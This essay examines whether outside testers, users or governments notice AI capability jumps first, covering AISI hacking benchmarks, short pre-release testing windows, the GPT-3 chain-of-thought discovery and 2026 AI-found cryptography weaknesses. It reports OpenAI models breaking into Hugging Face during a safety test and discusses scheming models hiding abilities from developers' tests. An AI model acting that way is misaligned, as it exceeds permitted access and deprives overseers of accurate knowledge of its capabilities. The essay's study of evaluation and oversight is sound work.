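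AISI's comparisons between companies may have been more valuable than any single result. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both scored well above even the faster trend. AISI could therefore see that two companies had built surprising models at about the same time, which Anthropic could not have learned from testing only its own.

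But AISI can no longer tell how large the jump was, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It did so even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fairly low figure that keeps new results comparable with old ones. AISI is now building harder ranges with active defences.

### Time, money and permission

Outside testers often get very little time with a model before its release. The table gives some testing periods from a list that miclchen compiled from public documents. An AI model did most of the collecting and miclchen only spot-checked the results, so individual entries may be wrong. The list also leaves out the many tests whose length nobody has published.

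| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests of serious risks, but none of the tests in the table lasted that long. The figures only partly support the testers' complaint to Axios about getting days instead of weeks. AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 is the shortest period in the table, but METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024, so short periods are not new.

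Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, received one version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and a second version two days later. It decided that designing suitable experiments would take too long and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic explained this in its system card, but when a developer publishes less, a reader who sees no warning from outside testers cannot know whether they found nothing or ran out of time.

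Short tests are especially bad at revealing abilities that take a long time to show. Anthropic describes the outside test of Mythos Preview's research skills as severely constrained by time, because the tasks take so long to run that testers could do only a limited number of experiments. The result is therefore a minimum estimate of the model's skills. Results from AISI's ranges are also minimum estimates, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens.

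Good tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, using serious unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Heelan had called for this sort of test. He avoided the expense by having an agent find the flaw, but he was attacking a much smaller program than a browser.

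Developers have other advantages that money alone doesn't buy. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become if criminals trained them further, it ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods. OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and skills for such work. The reviewers' advice changed the experiments, but OpenAI's staff would have been the first to see any alarming result.

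An outside tester who notices a jump before release may need the developer's permission to tell anyone else. OpenAI has published extracts from the confidentiality agreements its testers sign. The agreements treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it checks publications for accuracy and confidential material, and that no payment depends on the results. The confidentiality terms make an exception for noncommercial research on the public version of a model.

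Testers also depend on companies to invite them back. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this dependence explains the short access periods and restricted connections. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched the model to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, a government institute. Comparable American organisations did get access. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

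Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The Next Web points out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so Anthropic's decision may have been a single exception. But even one exception could keep AISI from noticing a capability jump early if the withheld model is the one that contains it.

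### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thinks outside testers currently get access to models too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. By the time a developer invites outsiders to test a finished model, its staff have already tested earlier versions and often used them for their own work. A capable model with bad aims could do damage during that period, so Hobbhahn wants outsiders to test models during training.

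In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, during a safety test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR had already warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a developer's staff could misuse an unreleased model and that thieves could steal its parameters. METR wanted earlier tests for dangerous capabilities and better forecasts before training began.

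Hobbhahn's argument is mainly about models that misbehave, not about noticing what models can do, but the two overlap if a model hides its abilities. In *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a researcher at Apollo discusses scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals and conceals its intentions or abilities from its developer. A model just learning to scheme would probably do it clumsily and reveal its scheming in its written reasoning. By the end of training, it might scheme well enough that tests of the finished model would show nothing. The researcher thinks it somewhat more likely than not that scheming would be easier to catch during training, but acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a full case of it.

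The post proposes three kinds of assessment. Outsiders could test versions of the model that the developer saves during training, or send their tests for the developer to run. They could examine the training data and the tasks the model was rewarded for. They could also review the developer's record of what went wrong and how it changed the training in response, which the researcher thinks would put fewer trade secrets at risk than inspecting the data. All this could happen during training, so it need not delay a release.

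The case for earlier access is simpler for ordinary capabilities, because it doesn't depend on the model hiding anything. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement, and an outside tester who got access in the last week could not have warned anyone before then. A tester with access to the versions saved during training might have seen the jump as early as Anthropic did, and could have judged it without Anthropic's interest in the outcome.

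Early results go out of date as training continues, and testing every saved version would be very expensive. AISI suggests testing when something important has changed, such as when a model beats the previous best on general tests during training, a developer gives it new tools, or outside researchers publish a better way to draw out what models can do.

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before letting outsiders examine their training runs. Training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets, and some could be summed up in a sentence or two, which a visitor could remember whatever security was in place. Outsiders also can't learn to examine a training run without access to one. The researcher at Apollo suggests starting with old runs, or with the small amount of training data that separates two versions of a model that behave differently.

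In the post itself, the researcher doubts that outsiders would help much with problems that developers already want to solve, because developers know their own systems better. Outsiders are most useful where developers have little reason to look. That reasoning supports outside tests for scheming, but it weakens the claim that outsiders would notice new capabilities first. Companies badly want to know when a model gets better at programming or research. They have less commercial reason to look for abilities that would mostly help criminals, so outsiders probably have more to contribute there.

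Developers began to accept some of these demands in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic promised to let independent testers work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Six days later more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that testers have no other significant business with the companies and keep full editorial control of their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations and let them disagree in public.

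On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and study its models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Its staff can't publish what they learn from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

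The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of organisations, but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements give testers much less access than Altman had promised. Apollo has since complained that OpenAI narrowed the project, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. OpenAI's first agreements also concentrate on whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work, so the testers might come across a capability jump, but looking for one is not their main task.

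## The case that users notice first

An outside tester, even one embedded at OpenAI, has to decide in advance what to test. Users are trying to get work done or amuse themselves, and between them they ask for things no test plan contains. People who expect users to notice first think users will discover many abilities this way, after release and often by accident.

Users could plausibly notice a jump first because there are so many of them. Suppose a model shows some ability in one conversation out of a million. A developer that runs a thousand varied tests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If 700 million people each have one conversation with the model in a week, about 700 of them will see it. But at least one of those 700 also has to realise that the ability is new, which is harder.

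### The players who got GPT-3 to show its working

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it gave only selected people direct access. Others could use the model through AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types what a character says or does and the model continues the story. Subscribers could choose a setting called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3.

GPT-3 could usually add three-digit numbers, but OpenAI's paper had found it poor at other simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, an article by the writer Gwern Branwen, players and other early users found a way round this in July 2020 by setting up a conversation with a fictional character and having the character work through the problem step by step. With some coaxing, GPT-3 then solved problems that it otherwise got wrong.

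Some players posted their results on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Branwen's *inner monologue (AI)* directory, a reading list on the subject, includes several of these posts. In one thread, players discovered the trick while talking to Holo, a wolf deity from a series of Japanese novels. On 17 July, a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted two similar experiments from AI Dungeon. In one, GPT-3 tried possible answers one at a time and checked each.

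Zachary Robertson, another early user, worked more systematically. He asked GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers, telling it only that the method had two steps. It explained the first step badly but recovered when he prompted it again. He then ran two separate conversations, one to pick out the next number and one to keep a running total. GPT-3 managed small sums this way but struggled with large ones, and Robertson said he had almost given up several times.

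Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, explained why the trick works. GPT-3 writes one token at a time and does a fixed amount of computation for each. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must solve the whole problem within that one token's computation. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can use them to work out the answer, as a person uses scratch paper.

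Branwen adds that mistakes compound, as they do with the five-digit answers in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. If smaller, clearer steps raise a model's chance of getting each of five steps right from 90% to 99%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 59% to 95%. Compounding may also explain why small models gain little from the trick, since they make too many mistakes even on easy steps.

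### From a trick to a measured result

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper that made the method famous, came out in January 2022, 18 months after the players' discovery. Its lead author, Jason Wei, was at Google. Some users knew about the ability within two months of GPT-3's announcement, so the gap between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper overstates how long the ability went unnoticed.

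It is less clear how much the players understood. Branwen says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely, and that he pointed out at the time that GPT-2 and earlier models could not do this. If so, they had recognised a jump. Branwen wrote the article after the event, but Reynolds and McDonell had already credited both KaryoKleptid and Robertson in February 2021, almost a year before the Google paper.

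Robertson called the idea unoriginal and said only that he knew of no earlier implementation. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of a 2026 article in The Atlantic, says he did not know he had contributed to a breakthrough. It also describes a 4chan poster who reasoned that a model built on human language needs to be spoken to like a person. That is a fair rough explanation, but nobody on 4chan had measured how often the trick worked or on which problems.

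The early demonstrations also left room for doubt because a person usually steered the model through each step, so it was hard to tell how much of the work the person had done. Reynolds and McDonell tried to remove the person by adding the general phrase "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" to the prompt. In one of their examples, the function *f*(*x*) multiplies *x* by itself, and the task is to find *f*(*f*(3)). GPT-3 wrote out some steps and arrived at 27, but the right answer is 81, because *f*(3) is 9 and *f*(9) is 81. The paper doesn't mention the mistake. The output looked like a worked solution, but only a systematic test could show whether such solutions were usually right.

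Wei and his co-authors ran that kind of test, giving models the same problems with and without worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. On a set of school maths problems, eight such examples raised the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, from 18% to 57%. With them, PaLM outscored a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained for these problems and paired with a second model to check its answers.

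The Google team repeated the tests on models of different sizes from five families and ran controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra text but no steps. In another, it gave its reasoning only after the answer. Neither control did much better than ordinary prompting, so the steps accounted for most of the gain. The players had found the ability, but the Google team established how large it was and which models had it.

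There is little evidence that the players influenced the Google team. The final version of the Google paper cites Reynolds and McDonell, but on a different point, how much results vary with the prompt. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey of the field, traces the method to work by Nye and colleagues, who had models write intermediate calculations on what they called scratchpads. Researchers had been training models to explain their answers to algebra problems since at least 2017. The players found the method first, but the academics could well have found it without them, so Branwen's description of the academic papers as rediscoveries seems the safest reading.

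The discovery proved very important. By 2023, according to Branwen, developers routinely trained models on step-by-step solutions, which led to large gains. Models trained specially to reason this way followed in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that in May 2026 one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics on its first attempt. The Atlantic's article about the players appeared in April 2026, so most of its readers probably learned of their role nearly six years after the discovery.

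### Websites, translations and photographs

Another well-known discovery from GPT-3's first summer was that it could build a web page from a description. Sharif Shameem, who ran a start-up called Debuild, posted a demonstration of this in July 2020. Business Insider reported that he typed that he wanted the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons. On 17 July he posted a small working app made the same way. A commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter had already mentioned the ability on 15 July, in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020).

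Dario Amodei recalled that OpenAI's staff learned from a tweet that GPT-3 could make websites, and that tweet was probably one of these demonstrations. OpenAI's launch page for the service already advertised code completion, so the company knew about the general ability and Shameem had found a new use for it.

Demonstrations like this can make a model look more capable than it is, because the user's program often does part of the work. The day after Shameem's app, the designer Jordan Singer showed a tool that turned a sentence into a layout for a phone app. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 wrote a simple description of the screen, and Singer's program arranged the parts and fetched the pictures and icons.

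Early users also showed that OpenAI had underestimated abilities it had tested. Reynolds and McDonell repeated OpenAI's test of French-to-English translation on two smaller versions of GPT-3. OpenAI had scored the models on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a human. With OpenAI's prompt format and no example translations, the larger of the two models scored 18.7. When Reynolds and McDonell changed the prompt to "French: [sentence to translate] English:", the score rose to 33.3, compared with 27.9 for OpenAI's format with ten examples.

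With the original prompt, GPT-3 often did not translate at all. It wrote another French sentence, or left a blank as in a student exercise. A low score can therefore mean that the model did the wrong task, and OpenAI's figures did not separate this from bad translation. The simple prompt helped the smaller model less. That model scored 23.5 with the simple prompt and 25.1 with OpenAI's ten examples.

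Better prompting also raised GPT-3's score on Word in Context, the test on which it had seemed to do no better than guessing. In a 2020 experiment listed in Branwen's directory, GPT-3 reached 69% on the practice portion, where guessing would score about 50%. So GPT-3 already had at least part of the ability that had seemed to need a much larger model. The people who ran these experiments were measuring the model on purpose, which makes them outside testers, but Reynolds and McDonell say their work built on methods that users had shared on blogs and social media.

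Later examples are harder to credit to users. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about watching OpenAI's o3 guess where photographs were taken, and in 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that AI could identify her from 150 words of her writing. Both articles drew attention to abilities with obvious consequences for privacy. But a developer could have measured either ability before release, so the articles don't establish that users noticed them first.

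### Early customers and curious staff

Some people get early access to a model, as outside testers do, but behave like users because they bring their own work instead of a list of abilities to measure. Most of GPT-3's first users were in this group. OpenAI had let Branwen into its trial service by June 2020, and the company behind AI Dungeon had a version of the model to build on.

Mozilla was in a similar position with Mythos Preview. While trying to fix Firefox, it learned a good deal about how well the model could find flaws. Early customers like this can be very good judges because they know what their product looked like before and what a person would have needed to get the same result. But the developer usually has some influence over them, and when it chooses who gets early access, it also affects which kinds of work they will try.

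A developer's own staff can also discover a capability as users. The Anthropic engineers who got an exploit from Mythos Preview overnight count as part of the developer, but they found out what the model could do much as a customer would.

Staff may now spend six weeks or more with a model before release, which gives the developer some of the advantage that users would otherwise have. But a few thousand employees will still miss things. Most work on software or AI research, so they are more likely to discover that a model can fix a program than that it can tutor someone in Indonesian.

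### Why users often see a jump without recognising it

In 2020, an AI Dungeon player used GPT-3 to study Indonesian. The player found that the model could switch between formal and casual Indonesian and explain the difference, even though Indonesian made up only about 0.06% of its training text. OpenAI's translation scores would not have revealed this, because they measured how closely a sentence matched a reference translation.

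The same player asked GPT-3 for a love poem to coffee in Russian and got one. The player didn't know Russian and could only check that the poem was on the right topic by running it through Google Translate. Someone else who tried the game in Russian got gibberish.

That second person may not have been using GPT-3. Players worked out that some ways of starting a game gave them a weaker model even when they had chosen Dragon, so an attempt to repeat an impressive result could fail even if GPT-3 was capable of it. A user who doesn't know which model answered, or with what settings, can't easily tell whether an ability is new.

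Users can notice a jump more easily when they can check the answer. The players could confirm a multiplication with a calculator, which is one reason their discovery holds up so well. Judging a new idea in mathematics takes much more knowledge. Jared Lichtman, Terence Tao and other mathematicians have used a method suggested by output from GPT-5.4 Pro to prove two conjectures from 1966. They say mathematicians seem to have overlooked the method since a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős. Someone without their training might have read the same output without realizing it contained anything new.

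Users who recognise a jump usually have something to compare it with. Branwen had spent a long time generating poetry with GPT-2, and had to read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth keeping. With GPT-3 and a good prompt, he had to read about five. His standard was a matter of taste, but he applied it to both models. Most people who post a surprising conversation can't make that comparison.

Even when users recognise something important, other people may not hear of it or believe it. An early list of GPT-3's feats included a conversation in which a character with fake wolf ears explained formal logic, with a reasonable warning that the example came from an anonymous poster and might be fake. Reynolds and McDonell helped by describing users' methods in a paper that academics could cite, but the Google paper still came out 11 months later. Some users, especially criminals, also have good reasons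 to keep quiet.

Discoveries by users may have become rarer. When players found that GPT-3 could work through a sum, the trick cost almost nothing to try, and OpenAI had not built it into the model. Developers now train models to write out their reasoning, so users no longer have to discover that trick. Developers also test for more abilities and give their staff more time with each model. Some of the most worrying skills are also expensive to find, and few people would pay for a search like the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD out of curiosity.

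On the other hand, far more people use AI than in 2020, and they can connect models to tools that GPT-3's first users did not have. Emotional and persuasive effects may also show up mainly during long use. Nobody seems to have counted the jumps that users found first, so it is unclear whether the number has gone up or down. A count would be difficult even for GPT-3's early months. By February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell had already decided that users' experiments were too scattered to compile.

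## The case that governments notice first

Secrecy is central to the case for governments. Intelligence agencies seldom publish what they find, so even a careful count of public discoveries would miss most of theirs. An agency that spotted a jump in AI before anyone else might have told nobody. Agencies have been years ahead of academics and companies before, in cryptography, and the rest of the world learned about it only decades later.

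The two best-documented cases from 2026 support a weaker claim, that developers recognised the jump and some officials heard about it before the developers announced anything.

### Two precedents from cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in a secret paper that this step was unnecessary. The recipient would publish one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them. Ellis showed that such a system was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a practical way to build one.

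Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a way to encrypt messages with a public key in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers together and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the original primes. Working those out from a large product took far too long to be practical. Soon afterwards, his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

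Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976, nearly seven years after Ellis's paper. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, a method named after their initials and closely related to Cocks's. GCHQ did not publicly disclose its earlier work until December 1997, by which time people were using RSA to shop online.

GCHQ clearly found the method first, but it may not have been the first to recognise its importance. The agency seems to have made little use of it, partly because computers were slow at the time. The outside inventors saw that strangers would one day need to communicate securely, and companies built an industry on their work.

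The other precedent is differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. With a perfect cipher, the differences between the encrypted messages would look random. If some differences turn up more often than chance would produce, the attacker can use them to learn about the key.

In 1994, Don Coppersmith revealed that his team at IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, by 1974. The team was then designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, apparently knew about the technique already. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept it secret to protect the country's lead over others. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered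 it independently and published it around 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to the design made the cipher much weaker, which suggested that the designers had known what to guard against.

The agencies' lead had limits even then. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which worked better against DES. The designers had not protected the cipher especially well against it, so they may not have known about it.

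### Why the precedents may not carry over

In the 1970s GCHQ and the NSA employed many of the world's best cryptographers, and few academics worked on the subject. Breakthroughs depended mainly on talent, and Clifford Cocks of GCHQ came up with his public-key encryption method in a single evening. But an agency's staff can't discover what an unreleased AI model can do just by thinking about it. Companies own the strongest models, so an agency has to ask for access, steal a copy or train a comparable model itself.

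Agencies may still be better at judging what a model has produced, so they might be the first to understand a capability that a developer saw first. Experienced code-breakers could probably have checked Mythos Preview's attack on shortened AES in less than the month it took Anthropic's researchers, and they would also know which important systems relied on the cipher. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and cope with an unexpected encryption crisis.

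The DES story is a closer parallel to AI than GCHQ's secret is, because IBM, a private company, made the discovery through its own research. The NSA recognised how valuable it was and asked IBM to keep it secret. Something similar happened in 2026.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

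The public already knew from Anthropic's work on HAWK and AES that AI could do this kind of research. But for some time, only the companies and a few officials knew about the new findings, which concerned algorithms in use.

VandeHei reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. One worry among intelligence officials was that China might steal it.

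*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. Reuters' sources say OpenAI also paused its work, but VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company did. Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, though the companies confirmed in their own statement that they told the government before the public.

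These dates suggest roughly how long the government knew before it warned the public. If Anthropic paused at the NSA's request by the end of October, the agency knew at least 32 days before its public warning on 2 December. If the private talks began before summer ended on 22 September, officials knew at least 71 days before the warning. But the early talks may have been about fast progress in general, so officials could have learned about the particular weaknesses later.

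Meanwhile the NSA was already telling people to replace their encryption because future quantum computers could break much of it. On 1 October NSA (2026) announced new measures to protect the government's most sensitive networks from those computers. Governments had been planning for years to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand them. The same switch also protects against the new AI findings, so an agency in that position can push people to prepare without revealing everything it knows. An outsider who read only the October announcement would have had no reason to suspect a jump in AI.

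The most important lag for this case is the time between a researcher recognising the weaknesses and the company telling the government, which remains secret. "Promptly" could mean a day or several weeks. The government was the first to speak publicly about the findings, but it learned about them from the companies.

### A week of mixed messages

The public learned about the findings in pieces. In late November people were speculating that AI was about to break encryption, partly because of rumours that a model had nearly solved P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. A solution could upend modern cryptography. The rumours were overblown, according to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. People who repeated them had the general subject right but knew nothing about the actual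 weaknesses, so they don't count as having noticed the jump.

On Monday 30 November Anthropic announced separately that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. An independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, pointed out that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic agreed that the result had no practical consequences for today's systems, but said the result lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods.

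Two days later, the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (NSA, 2026). It described these discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a significant threat, and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported the call.

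On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". None of the agencies named the companies or the algorithms, so readers couldn't tell whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice result. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noticed two clues that it didn't. The NSA wrote "companies" in the plural, and its advice left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

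The advice gave readers few other clues. It told operators to remove several methods that the government had never approved for its own sensitive systems, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. But it didn't say that anyone had weakened these methods, and it suggested larger versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned about it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The Financial Times reported the same day that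 unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic had found the weaknesses, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies confirmed the report on Saturday.

By then Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies had fallen sharply, and officials were trying to calm people down. "People don't need to hoard food," one official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay for *The world is not ending* (2026). According to the article, even cybersecurity experts were struggling to work out how serious the threat was.

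The official messages can all be true, although they sounded contradictory. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, when they have a better attack. A secret that must stay safe for 20 years may therefore already be at risk, even if nobody can break the encryption today. Some equipment has built-in encryption that can't easily be updated, so a bad purchase this year could leave a weakness for as long as the equipment lasts. These risks give an intelligence agency good reason to hurry, but not someone with an ordinary bank account.

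The organisations that know most about the findings have set the earliest deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had planned. Britain still wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and the US government gives its agencies until 2035 to finish. This suggests that the companies take the weaknesses seriously, although a company can also replace its encryption much more easily than a whole government can.

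### Whether the NSA already knew

The NSA may have known about these weaknesses for years. The companies say the flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so a team of human experts could have found them. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, might not know everything the NSA knows.

VandeHei says the companies' progress "spooked" the NSA. That reaction and the request to pause would make sense whether or not the agency already knew about the weaknesses. If they were new to the NSA, it would worry about American secrets. If it had been using them to read other countries' messages, it would worry that rivals could soon find them too, or that its targets would switch to better encryption. Similarly, the NSA wanted IBM to stay quiet about an attack that the agency apparently already knew.

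However, the capability jump in AI is a model's ability to find a weakness in a cipher, not the weakness itself. In all the published accounts, the companies told the government about that ability. An agency that had known the mathematics since the 1990s could still have been surprised that a model worked it out.

The NSA might also have seen the jump in its own tests. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public realises, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei doesn't say when the NSA gets access to these models or what it has found in them. If access begins during training, the agency could sometimes see a new ability almost as early as the developer does, and its cryptographers might be quicker to recognise it.

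### Who in government knew about Mythos Preview

Different parts of a government can learn about the same model weeks apart. Anthropic briefed some US officials about Mythos Preview before it announced the model on 7 April 2026. By 19 April the NSA was using the model. CISA, which helps civilian departments and companies defend important networks, had received a briefing but still had no access on 21 April.

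Officials who have only been briefed can pass on a warning, but those with access can also try the model on the systems they are responsible for and find out which ones it can break into. CISA helps others prepare for attacks, so it had at least as much use for the model as the NSA, which breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones.

In June, intelligence agencies were finding flaws in their own classified systems. Outsiders could hardly have found these flaws, because they can't see the systems. But the agencies found them more than two months after Anthropic had recognised the jump. Learning where they were vulnerable was probably more useful to the agencies than being first to learn that the model could find flaws.

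The NSA was using the model within 12 days of the announcement and within 54 days of its wide release to Anthropic's staff. Both figures are upper limits, because the agency may have started before 19 April. Even if it started on the day of the first briefing, Anthropic must already have known enough to give that briefing. Britain had a separate source in AISI, whose tests probably produced results shortly before the announcement.

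### How governments come to be told

In the United States, the federal arrangements for telling the government about a new AI model are voluntary. A June 2026 order set up vetting of models, and in September the leading companies signed a set of commitments called the White House Accord. A company that used a model only internally, or reported a discovery late, might annoy officials, but neither arrangement sets a legal deadline.

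Officials can still put a lot of pressure on companies. After the cryptography findings became public, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that AI companies had committed in the Accord to act responsibly. The government had already persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while officials assessed the model. VandeHei compares the NSA's involvement to a secret regulatory regime.

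Some state and European rules do set deadlines, which the table summarises.

| Rule | Does it cover models used only internally? | When is a report due? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they put people in imminent danger. |
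| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Yes, along similar lines. | Safety incidents within 72 hours. |
| The EU code of practice, which companies choose to sign | Partly. It covers internal use of models on their way to the European market. | A full report by the time the model goes on the market. Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. |

The shortest reporting deadlines, California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours, would rarely help a government notice a capability jump, because they start only after an incident, such as a death or a developer losing control of a model. A researcher's discovery that a model can write exploits or attack a cipher would not start either one.

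The summaries that companies regularly send to California could reveal a jump, but slowly. If a company's staff recognised a jump the day after it sent a summary, the next might not be due for three months. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement, and that whole period could have fallen between two summaries. The summaries also go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is known more for responding to natural disasters than for assessing attack code.

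The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, a certain amount of training compute. The Commission can therefore find out before training ends that a very large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

The NSA is considering requiring companies to give it a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking work, according to The Jerusalem Post. It may also require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, and limit how far customers can use AI to look for weaknesses. Reuters' sources say the agency has shared these proposals with companies, but it is unclear whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

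A first-look rule would make the NSA more likely to hear about a discovery soon after the developer did. It wouldn't make the NSA the first to notice, since somebody at the company would still have to recognise that a finding was significant. If Anthropic's researchers had accepted Mythos Preview's report that there was nothing to find in AES, they would have had nothing to show the agency.

The other proposals could reduce the number of people able to notice a capability jump. Clearances would keep some academics and foreign researchers away from the work, and limits on customers would stop many outsiders from testing public models. Supporters can reply that a method for breaking encryption is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and that companies may not be able to protect it from spies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide "who sees what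 when" in this area.

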